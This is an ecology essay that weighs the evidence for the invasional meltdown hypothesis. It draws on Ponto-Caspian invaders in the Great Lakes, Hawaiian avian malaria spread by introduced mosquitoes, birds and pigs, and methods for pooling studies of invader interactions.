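The fig and its wasp have an obvious bond because they evolved together. Coevolved species assembly, one of Ricciardi and Simberloff's five mechanisms, extends this idea to whole groups of species that share an evolutionary history, which are thought to harm one another less and help one another more. Ecologists have applied it to species from the Black and Caspian Sea region that met again in the Great Lakes.

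One of the better examples is the flatworm *Bucephalus polymorphus*, a parasite from the Black and Caspian Sea region. It must live first in zebra mussels, then in fish of the carp family, and finally in pike-perch. An unrelated mussel probably could not replace the zebra mussel as its first host. As the zebra mussel and the pike-perch invaded other European waters, the parasite became able to complete its life cycle there. It spread into inland lakes and killed large numbers of carp-like fish.

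Jelena Pantel and her colleagues published simulations in 2017 that support the idea. Ricciardi and Simberloff report that the number of successful introductions rose more steeply with the number of attempts when the introduced group had a shared history, so the same number of attempts produced more invaders.

The field evidence is less favourable. Braga, Gómez-Aparicio and colleagues (2017), in *Structuring evidence for invasional meltdown*, classified 150 studies, most of which supported some form of the hypothesis. The weaker support they found among species from the same native range depends heavily on how they weighted the studies:

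| Result | Same native range (33 studies) | Different native ranges (43 studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting, each study counted once | 57.6% | 60.5% |
| Supporting, weighted | 31.1% | 57.7% |
| Undecided, weighted | 48.2% | 28.8% |
| Questioning, weighted | 20.7% | 13.5% |

Counted once each, 19 of the 33 studies and 26 of the 43 were supportive, which is hardly a difference at all. The weight of a study was

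*w* = *m* × √*n* × *i* × *j*

where *m* is a score for the method, *n* the number of introduced species, *i* a score for the type of interaction and *j* a score for the ecological level. A field experiment on four interacting species that measured effects on a whole ecosystem would get 8 × 2 × 8 × 8 = 1,024. A laboratory experiment on one species' effect on individuals of another would get 2 × √2 × 1 × 1, or about 3. So a single study could count for more than 300 others.

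Giving more weight to field experiments on whole communities is reasonable, but Braga and colleagues concede that the exact weights are somewhat arbitrary. With only 33 studies in the group, a few heavily weighted ones could decide the result. Many of the heavily weighted studies with a shared range also found both help and harm, and about half of the studies overall gave no information on shared range. The review is therefore a reason to doubt that a shared past generally makes species more helpful, but only weak evidence that it makes them less helpful.

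Braga and colleagues also cite research showing that facilitation is more common between distantly related species. How closely two species are related seems to be a separate matter from how long they have lived together. A fig tree and a wasp, for example, are very distantly related but have a very long history together.

The premise that species with a shared past harm one another less has a more serious problem. Bertelsmeier and colleagues report that many pine insects are minor pests at home but do far more damage in southern plantations, where the trees are highly susceptible and the insects have left their own enemies behind. Reuniting only some of the species from an old community can therefore make a relationship between them more harmful than it was at home.

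Species can also help one another without having met before. The Argentine ant, from South America, protects an Asian scale insect from predators on Californian citrus trees. The Douglas fir and ponderosa pine on Isla Victoria came from western North America, where wild boar are not native. But boar had long eaten underground fungi in Eurasia, and they kept eating them in Argentina.

Braga and colleagues suggest that what matters is a species' experience with a particular kind of partner, and whether that experience was helpful. This fits the boar better than a rule about shared native ranges does. The Colorado potato beetle is another insect that followed a plant. It came from the southern plains of the United States and fed on wild relatives of the potato, a crop from South America. In the mid-1800s it began eating cultivated potatoes, and later spread with them across Europe and into Asia.

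## Whether facilitation sped up invasions of the Great Lakes

The strongest claim about invasional meltdown is that invaders accumulate faster because they help one another. The Great Lakes of North America are the best place to test this claim because records of introduced species there go back two centuries and the supply of new arrivals dropped sharply after 2006. That drop helps to separate the effect of new arrivals from the effect of invaders helping one another.

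Many of the lakes' recent invaders come from the Black, Azov and Caspian Seas and the rivers that feed them. Biologists call these species Ponto-Caspian. They include the zebra mussel, the closely related quagga mussel, a small bottom-living fish called the round goby, and several amphipods, which are shrimp-like crustaceans.

Most of them crossed the Atlantic in ballast water. A ship that isn't fully loaded pumps harbour water into its tanks to stay stable, along with whatever is living in it, and releases the water when it picks up cargo at its destination. Ricciardi's article in The Conversation, *Ballast water management is reducing the flow of invasive species*, traces the zebra mussel to a ship that left eastern Europe in the mid-1980s with mussel larvae in its tanks. Ballast water had been the main route into the lakes since 1959, when the modern St Lawrence Seaway opened them to larger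 ocean ships.

In 1993 Canada and the United States began requiring ships to replace freshwater ballast with seawater before entering the Great Lakes. The salt was supposed to kill freshwater animals, but many Ponto-Caspian species tolerate a wide range of salinity. In *Recent mass invasion of the North American Great Lakes by Ponto-Caspian species*, Ricciardi and MacIsaac (1999) interpreted a series of these arrivals as support for the new idea of invasional meltdown.

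### What the mussels do to a lake

A mussel filters algae and other particles out of the water and drops what it doesn't use on the lake floor. This moves food from the open water to the bottom, as Glon (2017) describes, and the clearer water lets plants grow deeper. The shells also build up into beds full of gaps where small animals can hide and feed.

In *Facilitative interactions among aquatic invaders* (2001), Ricciardi collected examples of species that benefited from the mussels. In Lake Erie, mussel beds increased the biomass of a Ponto-Caspian amphipod, *Echinogammarus ischnus*, twentyfold. Across several sites, a tenfold increase in mussel density was associated with about three and a half times as many of these amphipods, though mussel density explained only about a third of the variation. The European faucet snail, which grazes on the film that grows on mussel shells, tripled its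 numbers in the St Lawrence River. The snail also helps the mussels by keeping down sponges that can smother them. It doesn't seem to benefit everywhere, since two studies in south-western Lake Ontario found no significant change in its numbers.

The round goby can benefit from mussel beds throughout its life, because adults eat the mussels and young fish eat amphipods. *Zebra mussel beds* reports an experiment on how much extra prey makes up for the hiding places that a mussel bed gives the prey. Single gobies of two other Ponto-Caspian species were put in tanks with midge larvae that had buried themselves in sand, among stones or among live mussels. The mussels became the better feeding ground once they held at least twice as many larvae as the sand or stones.

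Real mussel beds often hold that many. The same paper lists eight field experiments that compared lake bottom with and without mussels. In seven of them, midge larvae were at least twice as plentiful among the mussels, by number or weight. Only four of nine surveys from before and after an invasion showed a doubling. Mussels therefore probably improve feeding for these gobies in many lakes, although trials that lasted an hour can't measure how many more gobies survive.

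Mussels and water plants may help each other. Wegner, Kronsbein and colleagues tracked Nuttall's waterweed, a North American plant, and the quagga mussel in Müggelsee, a shallow lake in Berlin, after both appeared in 2011 and 2012 (*Mutual Facilitation Among Invading Nuttall's Waterweed and Quagga Mussels*, 2019). By 2017 the mussels covered about a third of the lake and could filter up to twice its volume every day. The water had cleared, and the waterweed had become the most abundant underwater plant, giving the mussels more surface to settle on. But the phosphorus entering the lake had fallen by about two-thirds since the 1980s, which would also have cleared the water, and native plants spread too. Both invaders declined in 2018, perhaps because they had begun to compete for space.

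### The count of 2001

To find out whether invaders in the Great Lakes mostly help or hinder one another, Ricciardi searched the literature for direct interactions between pairs of introduced species there and in the St Lawrence. He found 101 such interactions.

| Type of interaction | Effects | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutualism | +/+ | 3 | Zebra mussel and faucet snail |
| Commensalism | +/0 | 14 | Amphipods living in mussel beds |
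| Exploitation | +/− | 73 | Round goby eating zebra mussels |
| Harm to one species only | −/0 | 4 | Carp spoiling the habitat of pondweed |
| Harm to both | −/− | 7 | Zebra and quagga mussels competing |

That makes 17 positive interactions and 11 purely negative ones, which is a small difference. If each of those 28 were equally likely to be positive or negative, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time. Four animals also appear twice among the commensalisms, once for each kind of mussel. *Recent history of nonindigenous species in the Laurentian Great Lakes* (Sturtevant, Mason and colleagues, 2019) has since reclassified one of them, the amphipod *Gammarus fasciatus*, as native. Without it, the totals are 15 positive and 10 negative.

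Most of the interactions are exploitative, so the result depends largely on how one interprets them. Ricciardi argued that they aren't purely negative, because many are like the alewife eating zebra mussel larvae, which does the mussels almost no harm. In 25 of the 73 exploitative cases, the newcomer benefited by exploiting an invader already present. This is a fair reason not to count them as resistance, but it doesn't show that the newcomers needed the food to establish. None of the 17 positive interactions involved a species that depended on its helper.

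Ricciardi also looked at how quickly biologists had discovered new invaders. By 2000 they had recorded 162 established species, 40 of them in the first half of the twentieth century and 76 in the second. The running total rose at an increasing rate, and a quadratic curve explained 4% more of the variation than a straight line. He concluded that the meltdown model described the lakes better than the biotic resistance model.

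But the pace was steady over the last few decades of the record. Biologists recorded 15 new species in the 1960s, 17 in the 1970s, 15 in the 1980s and 15 in the 1990s. The mussels arrived in the second half of the 1980s, so they can't have caused the earlier rise. Discoveries didn't speed up in the decade after they arrived, either. The 1993 ballast rules might have hidden some effect of the mussels, but the rules exempted most ships.

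### The dispute over the mussels

In *An alternative hypothesis to invasional meltdown in the Laurentian Great Lakes region*, DeVanna, Bodamer and colleagues (2011) argued that zebra and quagga mussels were simply good at helping other species in general. One or both mussels took part in all three of the mutualisms Ricciardi identified and in 8 of his 14 commensalisms.

Ricciardi and Simberloff are right that the original definition allows for a single dominant helper, but a single helper should not make invasions keep accelerating. If the mussels made the lakes easier to invade, a newcomer's chance of establishing would rise as the mussels spread and then level off. In the growth equation, *p* would increase while *b* stayed at zero. If arrivals held steady, invaders would accumulate faster than before, but at a constant rate. For the rate to keep increasing, the species that the mussels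 helped would have to help others in turn.

DeVanna and colleagues found only one possible case of this. The mussels probably helped the round goby, and the goby may have brought or supported two introduced parasites, but a later survey of gobies did not find one of the parasites. Ricciardi and Simberloff replied with an older chain that DeVanna and colleagues had missed. The sea lamprey, a parasitic fish, contributed to the collapse of the native lake trout in the 1940s and 1950s. With fewer trout to eat them, alewives multiplied enormously. They then became the main food of the Chinook salmon, a Pacific species, and helped it persist in Lake Michigan. Ricciardi had also suggested in 2001 that introduced salmon might have helped two large water fleas by eating the fish that prey on them.

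This is a good example of help passing from one invader to the next in the lakes, but it is weak evidence that help sped up the arrival of new species. Fishery agencies released the Chinook salmon on purpose, so the alewives helped the salmon persist but did not bring them in. The link to the water fleas is conjecture. The main chain was also in place before the mussels arrived, so it isn't evidence against the objection that the species the mussels helped had not gone on to help others.

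Kestrup and Ricciardi (2009) proposed a chain that starts with the mussels. *Echinogammarus* had quickly replaced *Gammarus* in mussel beds in the Great Lakes but not in the upper St Lawrence, where round gobies had only recently become common at some sites. Perhaps gobies eat more of the *Gammarus*, helping *Echinogammarus* replace it. If so, the mussels helped the goby and the goby helped *Echinogammarus*. But all these animals were already established, so the chain would change which of them was abundant without adding a species to the lakes.

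DeVanna and colleagues compared the mussels' effects on native and introduced species using 15 studies that had tested whether plants or bottom-living invertebrates changed in number where mussels were present. For introduced invertebrates, 58% of the effects were positive, compared with 33% for native ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but with 101 native groups and only seven introduced species, the comparison could easily have missed a real difference. One European clam appears in both lists. The data are consistent with the mussels helping both groups equally, but also with their helping introduced species considerably more.

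Ricciardi and Simberloff's best answer is that help to natives matters only if those natives keep newcomers out, and it works in either case. A goby that finds food in a mussel bed benefits even if a native perch also feeds there, unless the perch eats so much that little is left. But they also wrote that natives had not slowed "the accelerating invasion rate", and by 2025 the rate had been very low for more than a decade.

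The order of arrivals is a more serious problem. One species can help another establish only if it gets there first. DeVanna and colleagues checked 68 of Ricciardi's pairs and found that biologists had recorded the helper before the species it helped in only 36, about as many as one would expect if the order were random. First records can lag behind arrivals, so some of the dates may be wrong as arrival dates, but there is no sign that helpers generally came first.

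A helper that arrives late can still make an established species more abundant. *Cordylophora caspia*, a Ponto-Caspian relative of the jellyfish, had been inconspicuous in the Great Lakes for decades before biologists saw it growing thickly on mussel beds in Lake Michigan. Ricciardi and Simberloff concede that there are few definite cases of a species that needed another invader to establish in the lakes, but say there is ample evidence that invaders helped established populations grow. They seem to be right, but this supports only the claim that facilitation helped invaders multiply and spread, not that it made species accumulate faster.

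### What happened when fewer species arrived

Shipping was the main rival explanation. In his 2001 paper, Ricciardi found that the tonnage of cargo ships explained 62% of the variation in the number of invaders per decade over the twentieth century. When he counted only species that ships had probably carried, the figure fell to 43%. He suggested that facilitation might explain why the link was stronger for all invaders, since established species could help newcomers whatever their route. But shipping and the number of invaders both grew over the century, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other. Ricciardi said he couldn't clearly separate the effect of ships from that of facilitation.

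The 1993 ballast water rules could have separated the effects of facilitation and shipping if they had worked. Holeck, Mills and colleagues (2004) reported in *Bridging Troubled Waters* that the apparent invasion rate rose after the rules came in. The rise was consistent with a meltdown, especially with the mussels newly established, but the rules also had a large gap. Most ships entering the Seaway declared that they had no ballast on board, so they didn't have to exchange it. Their "empty" tanks still held an average of 47 tonnes of water and 15 tonnes of sediment, with live animals in both. After unloading their cargo, these ships took on lake water, which mixed with what was left in the tanks, and pumped the mixture out at another port.

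Canada in 2006 and the United States in 2008 began requiring all ocean-going ships to flush even nearly empty ballast tanks with seawater until the water in them was as salty as the ocean, and officials inspected every ship. In *Vector control reduces the rate of species invasion*, Ricciardi and MacIsaac (2022) compared three 13-year periods. Biologists discovered 19 new invaders from 1981 to 1993, 26 from 1994 to 2006, and 4 from 2007 to 2019, a drop of about 85% from the second period to the third. Changes in water temperature, the number of ships and how hard people searched did not explain this drop.

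The rise from 19 to 26 is small enough to be chance, so it is poor evidence that the mussels had made the lakes easier to invade. The fall to 4 is far too large to be chance, and it happened while the lakes held more established invaders than ever, including enormous numbers of mussels. Any help from those species was not enough to keep the invasion rate up once ships brought fewer newcomers.

The result shows that the pace of invasion depended mainly on how many species arrived, but it doesn't rule out that invaders helped one another. An 85% fall could mean that 85% fewer species arrived and each one's chance of establishing itself stayed the same, or that 90% fewer arrived and that chance rose by half. Distinguishing these would require a count of failed arrivals. Ricciardi and Simberloff now accept that changes in transport explain the rate "to a large extent", and claim only that a meltdown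 plausibly helped many species spread and multiply.

Newer counts also show that few species are arriving. Sturtevant and colleagues counted 188 established species in 2019, with only three new ones in the previous decade. Michigan State University's *State of the Great Lakes 2022 reports a refined look* lists four newcomers in a decade, all microscopic animals recorded between 2014 and 2016, and reports that ballast water has brought in no new species since 2006. The US government's NOAA Great Lakes Environmental Research Laboratory put the total at 192 in 2025. The total can rise without new arrivals because biologists keep revising it. Sturtevant and colleagues, for example, added 35 species that arrived before 1993 but were missing from an earlier list. Revisions may also raise the low count since 2007, but they would have to raise it a great deal to match the earlier periods.

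Species already in the lakes are still spreading. Biologists first detected the bloody red shrimp, a Ponto-Caspian species, in 2006 in waters connected to Lake Michigan. Swanson (2026) reports that in 2025 researchers caught 81 of the shrimp, including pregnant females, at two sites in the harbour of Duluth and Superior, so the species is now established in all five lakes. Ballast rules for ocean ships can't undo such an invasion, and help from other species may matter more for spreading within the lakes than it did for getting in.

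### The forecast for Great Britain

Ponto-Caspian species have also spread across western Europe. Gallardo and Aldridge (2015), in *Is Great Britain heading for a Ponto-Caspian invasional meltdown?*, studied 23 of them and warned that Britain might be on the brink of a meltdown. At least 14 were well established in the Rhine estuary and Dutch ports, a short voyage from Britain. Four had recently become established in Britain: the bloody red shrimp, two predatory amphipods and a worm. Gallardo and Aldridge's models suggested that another four, three amphipods or their relatives and a small shrimp-like animal, had probably arrived unnoticed. The risk of several species invading together was highest in south-east England.

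In the reviewed literature, 76% of the interactions among Ponto-Caspian invaders were positive or neutral. That is good evidence that these species can live together, but a meltdown requires species to help one another, and the figure includes neutral interactions. The forecast is based on how likely ships and other traffic are to carry each species and where conditions suit it. Adding up these risks would produce much the same map even if none of the 23 species helped another.

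Biologists next confirmed the quagga mussel, which was not among the four species the models expected to be in Britain already. Researchers identified it on 1 October 2014 in the Wraysbury River, near Heathrow airport, according to the University of Cambridge. If the Great Lakes are a guide, the mussel could make some of the other newcomers more abundant. But the zebra mussel, which affects lakes in much the same way, had been in Britain since the 1820s without setting off a wave of Ponto-Caspian invasions. The recent wave followed the 1992 opening of a canal between the Danube and the Rhine, which gave these species a direct route from the Black Sea to the ports across the Channel.

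## How introduced mosquitoes, birds and pigs spread malaria among Hawaii's native birds

Introduced species can do great damage together without making it easier for more species to invade. In Hawaii, an introduced mosquito spreads a parasite that causes malaria in native birds. Introduced birds help keep the parasite circulating, and feral pigs make pools where the mosquitoes can breed. The main victims are the honeycreepers, small forest birds found only in Hawaii. There were once 50 to 60 species, and 17 remain (Greenaway, 2026, *In the War On Mosquitos, Bird Advocates Shift Their Game Plan*).

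The parasite, *Plasmodium relictum*, multiplies inside a bird's red blood cells and destroys them, so a badly infected bird becomes anaemic. When a mosquito bites the bird, parasites enter the insect's gut with the blood and reproduce there. Their offspring move to the salivary glands, and the mosquito injects them into the next bird it bites. Birds that survive the first few weeks usually keep a low-level infection for life, so they can infect mosquitoes for years.

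The mosquito *Culex quinquefasciatus* reached Maui in 1826. *The Role of Introduced Diseases in the Extinction of the Endemic Hawaiian Avifauna* (Warner, 1968) traces it to the ship *Wellington*, whose crew emptied old water from the west coast of Mexico into a clean stream. People nearby soon complained of an itch from a new kind of fly that sang in the ear. Hawaii would have no avian malaria without this mosquito, as Environment Hawaiʻi's *As Temperatures Rise, So Do Mosquitoes* explains.

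The parasite's arrival is harder to date. Warner thought migrating ducks and shorebirds had been bringing malaria parasites to Hawaii for thousands of years before there were mosquitoes to spread them. Pacific RISA (2012), a climate research programme, says the parasite came with introduced birds, probably around 1871. Researchers have found only one lineage of the parasite in Hawaii, which fits a single introduction better than repeated introductions by migrating birds.

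Pigs dig muddy wallows, and they hollow out the trunks of tree ferns to eat the starchy core. Rain fills both, and mosquito larvae grow in the water.

### Birds in cages

By 1902, naturalists had noticed that Hawaiian forests were losing their birds even though the trees were still standing and in flower. Warner suspected disease and tested the idea on Laysan finches, honeycreepers from a remote island that the mosquito had never reached.

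In 1959 Warner brought 36 finches to the lowlands of Kauai in cages wrapped in cheesecloth. After a month in a mosquito-proof room, he moved 13 outdoors to a cage with mesh wide enough to let mosquitoes in and kept 13 inside. The first outdoor bird died after five nights, and all 13 were dead by the end of the sixteenth. None of the indoor birds died. Parasites had invaded 97% of the red blood cells in one sick bird.

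Warner thought that losing blood to the mosquitoes had probably weakened the outdoor birds as well. To find out how little exposure could cause severe malaria, he then put five of the indoor birds outside for three nights and brought them back in. Within 17 days three had died, and the other two had fairly severe malaria.

Two years later Warner exposed eight honeycreepers and 11 Japanese white-eyes, an introduced species, all from Kauai's mountain forests. Within ten days all eight honeycreepers had acute malaria, but only one white-eye was infected, and only lightly. The white-eyes were also bitten less, so this didn't prove that they resist the parasite better. At night Warner counted five to ten times as many mosquitoes on and around the honeycreepers. White-eyes sleep crouched, with their faces tucked into their feathers, which leaves little bare skin to bite.

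Later experimenters infected birds with controlled doses of malaria. Two studies infected native honeycreepers: the ʻiʻiwi in *Wildlife disease and conservation in Hawaii* (Atkinson, Woods and colleagues, 1995) and juvenile ʻapapane in *Effects of Malaria on Activity Budgets of Experimentally Infected Juvenile Apapane* (Yorinks and Atkinson, 2000). *Immunogenetics and Resistance to Avian Malaria in Hawaiian Honeycreepers* (Jarvi, Atkinson and Fleischer, 2001) gathered the results for introduced birds.

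| Bird | Origin | Source of infection | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| ʻIʻiwi | Native | One mosquito bite | 90% |
| Hawaiʻi ʻamakihi | Native | One mosquito bite | 13 of 20 |
| ʻApapane | Native | One mosquito bite | 5 of 8 |
| Nutmeg mannikin | Introduced | Mosquito bite | 0 of 7 |
| Japanese white-eye | Introduced | Injected blood | 0 of 5 |
| Red-billed leiothrix | Introduced | Injected blood | 0 of 5 |

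Every ʻiʻiwi that received several bites died. The groups of introduced birds were small, and even if the true death rate were 16%, a group of 17 would have no deaths about one time in twenty. But the native birds died at several times that rate. Malaria may be deadlier in the wild than in the cages, because infected ʻapapane flew less and wild birds have to fly to find food.

*The Epizootiology and Ecological Significance of Malaria in Hawaiian Land Birds* (van Riper et al., 1986) reports on blood samples taken from birds at 16 sites on the island of Hawaii. The malaria parasite was found from sea level to the tree line, but mostly at middle elevations, where mosquitoes and native birds overlapped most. The paper concludes that malaria probably did not become epidemic on the island until after about 1920.

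If they are right, malaria can't explain the silent forests of 1902. Birdpox, a virus that the same mosquito spreads, may explain some of those losses. Naturalists in the 1890s described honeycreepers with large growths on their feet and heads, and Warner's first group of Laysan finches developed similar growths within two weeks of exposure. The later date fits Lanai better, where native bird populations held steady until 1923 but were declining rapidly by 1932, even though the forest was intact.

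### A refuge that depends on cold

The parasite needs warmth to develop inside a mosquito. Laboratory experiments put the lower limit at about 13 °C. At a constant temperature of *T* degrees, development takes roughly

*D* = 86.2 / (*T* − 12.97) days

This comes to about 8 days at 24 °C, 21 days at 17 °C and 42 days at 15 °C. In the wild, the mosquito lives about ten days on average. If its death rate does not change with age or temperature, the share of mosquitoes that live long enough to pass the parasite on is e^(−*D*/10). That is 46% at 24 °C but only 1.4% at 15 °C. Warming from 15 to 16 °C would raise the share about fourfold, to 5.8%. Mosquitoes may live longer in cool weather, which would make the difference smaller. Even so, slight warming near the limit can greatly increase the share, and it also helps the mosquitoes breed.

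Warner found honeycreepers only above about 600 metres, where the mosquito became scarce. Freed, Cann and colleagues reported in *Increase in Avian Malaria at Upper Elevation in Hawai‘i* (2005) that most species now survived only above 1,500 metres, and that malaria had increased at 1,900 metres on the island of Hawaii.

Kauai's highest point is 1,598 metres, so it has no forest that high. In 1959 and 1961, Warner found no malaria in 18 honeycreepers from its uplands. Later surveys of the same plateau found infections increasing in some places, although the rate at one stream stayed at about 10%. The surveys weren't designed to identify the cause. Only 8 of the island's 13 historic forest bird species remain, and *Disease-driven collapse of the native Kauaʻi avifauna* (2025) gives the uphill spread of malaria as the likely reason.

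### How much the pigs add

Pigs increase the number of mosquitoes only where mosquitoes have few other places to breed. *Environmental and geographical factors influence the occurrence and abundance*, a survey of the mosquito on the island of Hawaii, included two sites in Hawaii Volcanoes National Park where staff control pigs. At Crater Rim, the researchers found no natural or pig-made pools suitable for larvae and caught few mosquitoes. At the Puʻu Unit, they caught more mosquitoes than anywhere else in the survey. Mosquitoes were breeding there in water tanks and containers that people had put out for weed-control crews and native damselflies.

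Crater Rim is also drier than the other mid-elevation sites, so the absence of pigs may not be the main reason it had so few mosquitoes. The Puʻu Unit is more informative, because a few containers there supported a large mosquito population without any pigs.

*Mitigating Future Avian Malaria Threats to Hawaiian Forest Birds from Climate Change* used simulations to estimate how removing pigs would affect native birds. At middle elevations, removal did little for the birds because natural cavities already held enough water for the mosquitoes. In high forests, it sustained ʻiʻiwi and ʻamakihi populations if warming was moderate. With more warming, it could still help the ʻamakihi, but the ʻiʻiwi declined anyway. Pigs therefore probably matter most in cool forests with little other standing water. The most vulnerable birds survive in these forests, so removing pigs there may be worthwhile even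 if it does little at lower elevations.

### Which birds infect the mosquitoes

Pacific RISA called introduced birds the perfect hosts because they show no signs of illness and stay infectious for a long time. This fits Warner's survey, in which all 17 white-eyes and house finches he tested in the Kauai lowlands had light infections. Other researchers thought native birds were the main source of infection because they carry more parasites in their blood.

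Seidl, Parise and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in pathogen load and the pathogen load–infectiousness relationship*, tested how much that difference matters. They let 820 mosquitoes feed on infected canaries and later checked whether the parasite had spread beyond the insects' guts. A bird with 100,000 times as many parasites infected only about 2.4 times as many mosquitoes. The researchers then analysed 4,218 blood samples from wild birds. Native species carried eight times as many parasites as introduced ones on average, but the team estimated that native birds infected 24.4% of the mosquitoes that bit them, compared with 20.2% for introduced birds.

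How often mosquitoes bite a species matters more. A mosquito has to bite twice to spread malaria, once to pick up the parasite and once to pass it on. If mosquitoes bite a species three times as often as its numbers would predict, each bird of that species contributes nine times as much to transmission. Introduced house finches made up only about 3% of the birds where they occurred but accounted for about 30% of the estimated transmission. White-eyes made up 34% of the birds and accounted for about 9%.

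Seidl and colleagues inferred the biting rates from how many birds of each species were infected. This assumes that all the species are equally easy to infect, which is doubtful for the nutmeg mannikin, since Atkinson and colleagues could not infect it. The result for house finches is therefore less certain than the one for parasite loads. After allowing for body size, a typical native species contributed about three times as much to transmission as a typical introduced one, but with so few species the difference could be due to chance.

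Native and introduced birds both appear to be reservoirs of malaria, which also persists in places where all the birds are introduced. If only native birds could infect mosquitoes, the disease might fade from a forest once it had killed most of them, and other native birds could then recolonise it. Introduced birds can keep infecting mosquitoes after the native birds have gone, so the forest remains dangerous to any that return.

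### Do the invaders help one another?

The malaria parasite could not have spread in Hawaii without the mosquito, so this case passes O'Loughlin and Green's strict test for a secondary invasion. The help seems to go only one way, however. The mosquito didn't need the parasite, since it was widespread by the late 1800s, decades before malaria seems to have become epidemic. Pigs may help the mosquito, but there is no sign that they gain anything from it.

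Introduced birds might gain from malaria if it kills native birds that compete with them. This would create a feedback loop, because introduced birds also sustain the disease. On Kauai, introduced species have increased while native species have collapsed. But changes in the forest could also favour introduced birds, so the timing alone doesn't show that malaria helped them.

At least one other introduced species, the mosquito *Aedes japonicus*, may limit the spread of malaria because its larvae compete with those of *Culex*. The simulations of pig removal also considered this effect.

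The Hawaiian case is much stronger as an example of synergistic impact than of an increasing rate of invasion, for which it provides no evidence. The parasite needs the mosquito to infect Hawaii's forest birds, and the mosquito harms them mainly by carrying diseases. Pigs and introduced birds make the harm worse in some places, but malaria can kill native birds without either.

### Attempts to break the chain

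Even where pigs are removed, mosquitoes can still breed in streams, natural cavities and containers. On Maui, the National Park Service decided against widespread pesticides and against removing breeding habitat, partly because native invertebrates use the same water. On Kauai, crews applied Bti, a bacterial product that kills mosquito larvae, on the ground for years and later from helicopters. Preliminary results showed that enough droplets reached the forest floor to kill larvae, according to the *Updates* page of Hawaiʻi's Department of Land and Natural Resources.

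The most ambitious attempt uses *Wolbachia*, bacteria that live inside many insects. When a male mosquito carrying one strain mates with a female carrying a different one, her eggs don't hatch. Male mosquitoes don't bite, so releasing huge numbers of them doesn't spread malaria. If released males outnumber wild males nine to one and are just as good at finding mates, only one mating in ten will be fertile. The adult population may fall by less than 90%, because the remaining larvae have less competition for food and mated females can fly in from elsewhere. Scientific American reports that the technique cut the numbers of a dengue-carrying mosquito by 90% on two Chinese islands.

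A coalition of agencies and conservation groups began releasing mosquitoes in Hawaii in 2023, with more than $49 million in federal money and $2.4 million from the state. By August 2024 it was dropping 500,000 males a week from helicopters on Maui and had released 14 million, according to Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2024). *Program begins releasing mosquitoes on Kauai to protect endangered honeycreepers* (Honolulu Star-Advertiser, 2025) describes larger releases on Kauai in February 2025, which followed a pilot study in October 2023. In November 2026 Greenaway reported that it had become less clear how the programme would proceed and that its backers were changing their plans.

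The releases came too late for Kauai's ʻakikiki. The last known wild bird, nicknamed Pakele, was last seen on 29 August 2025, six months after the larger releases began, and biologists now think the species is extinct in the wild. Maui Now's *Avian malaria linked to loss of ʻakikiki in wild, new research says* (2026) describes a study by Justin Hite, Lisa Crampton and Eben Paxton, who used monitoring data from 2015 to 2022. Nesting success stayed fairly stable while adult survival fell sharply and malaria infections increased, so rats or other nest predators are unlikely to have been the main cause of the decline.

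In 2016, researchers predicted that Kauaʻi would lose several bird species within a decade if the declines continued. By October 2026, the ʻakekeʻe was down to a few wild birds, and the ʻanianiau and the Kauaʻi ʻamakihi had populations below 500. On Maui, the most endangered honeycreepers are the kiwikiu and the ʻākohekohe. Wood (n.d.) gives counts of 157 kiwikiu and 1,768 ʻākohekohe. Big Island Video News (2023) reported that mosquitoes had put both species on course for extinction within two to ten years.

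Captive breeding has kept the ʻakikiki from dying out, but it carries risks. In August 2026 an unexplained illness killed honeycreepers, most of them ʻakikiki, at the Maui Bird Conservation Center (Maui Now, *Sudden and unexplained illness in honeycreepers reported at Maui Bird Conservation Center*, 2026). In September, 31 ʻakikiki were left in captivity. Conservationists are searching for Kauai's last honeycreepers and considering whether to move them to islands with higher forests (Schneck, *Some Hawaiian Birds Face Extinction as Mosquitoes Spread Avian Malaria*, 2026). Moving the birds might gain them some time, but those forests are warming too.

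## What the pooled studies show, including how often invaders hinder one another

In Hawaii the mosquito and the malaria parasite together kill far more native birds than either could alone. Most pairs of invaders are harder to judge, because each does some harm by itself. To tell whether a pair does more harm together than separately, researchers first have to work out how much combined harm to expect from their separate effects.

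Suppose a pond without invaders holds 100 native snails. An introduced crayfish alone would reduce them by 30, and an introduced fish alone would reduce them by 20. If the two together reduce the snails by 50, their impact is additive. A reduction of 70 would be synergistic, and one of 35 would be antagonistic. "Antagonistic" describes only the total harm to the snails, so the crayfish and the fish may not affect each other at all.

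Jackson (2015), in *Interactions among multiple invasive animals*, used this arithmetic to pool experiments. If *U* is the number of natives without invaders, and *A* and *B* are the numbers with each invader alone, the number to expect with both is

(*A* − *U*) + (*B* − *U*) + *U*

In the pond that is −30 − 20 + 100 = 50 snails. Fewer survivors than that mean synergy, and more mean antagonism.

This measure is biased towards finding antagonism. If the crayfish eats 30% of 100 snails and the fish eats 20% of the rest, the total loss is 44. That counts as antagonistic because adding their separate effects gives an expected loss of 50, even though neither invader changed the share the other ate. If each invader alone would remove 60 of the 100 snails, the expected loss is 120, so even wiping out every snail would count as antagonistic.

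Experiments that remove invaders are easy to misread in the opposite direction, by taking an antagonistic impact for a synergistic one. *Managing multi-species plant invasions when interactions influence their impact* (Brandt, Png and colleagues, 2023) describes two introduced grasses in the Brazilian savanna. Native plants recovered more when researchers removed both grasses than when they removed either one, and Brandt and colleagues call this a synergistic impact. But the same thing would happen in the pond, where the impact is antagonistic. With both invaders present, 65 snails survive. Removing the crayfish brings back 15 snails, removing the fish brings back 5, and removing both brings back 35. To tell the two kinds of impact apart, one has to add the losses each invader causes alone, 20 from the fish and 30 from the crayfish, and compare that total with the 35 snails lost when both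 are present.

In one experiment that Brandt and colleagues cite, an introduced legume helped an introduced thistle grow, but it helped less among native prairie plants. Together, the two did not reduce the natives by more than the sum of their separate effects.

### Counting studies for and against

The simplest way to pool research is to count how many studies support a hypothesis. *Support for major hypotheses in invasion biology is uneven and declining* (Jeschke, Gómez Aparicio and colleagues, 2012) scored 371 published tests of six hypotheses as supporting, questioning or undecided. Invasional meltdown had the highest rate of support, at 77% of 30 tests, compared with only 29% of 129 tests for biotic resistance.

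The two figures aren't comparable, so they don't show that invaders help one another more than residents resist them. The tests of biotic resistance measured whether places with more native species are harder to invade. A place can resist newcomers strongly even if its number of native species makes little difference, for instance if a single predator such as the red land crab provides most of the resistance. The tests of meltdown came mainly from a search for papers containing the word "meltdown", which ecologists have little reason to use when they describe invaders hindering one another, such as introduced crabs that fight.

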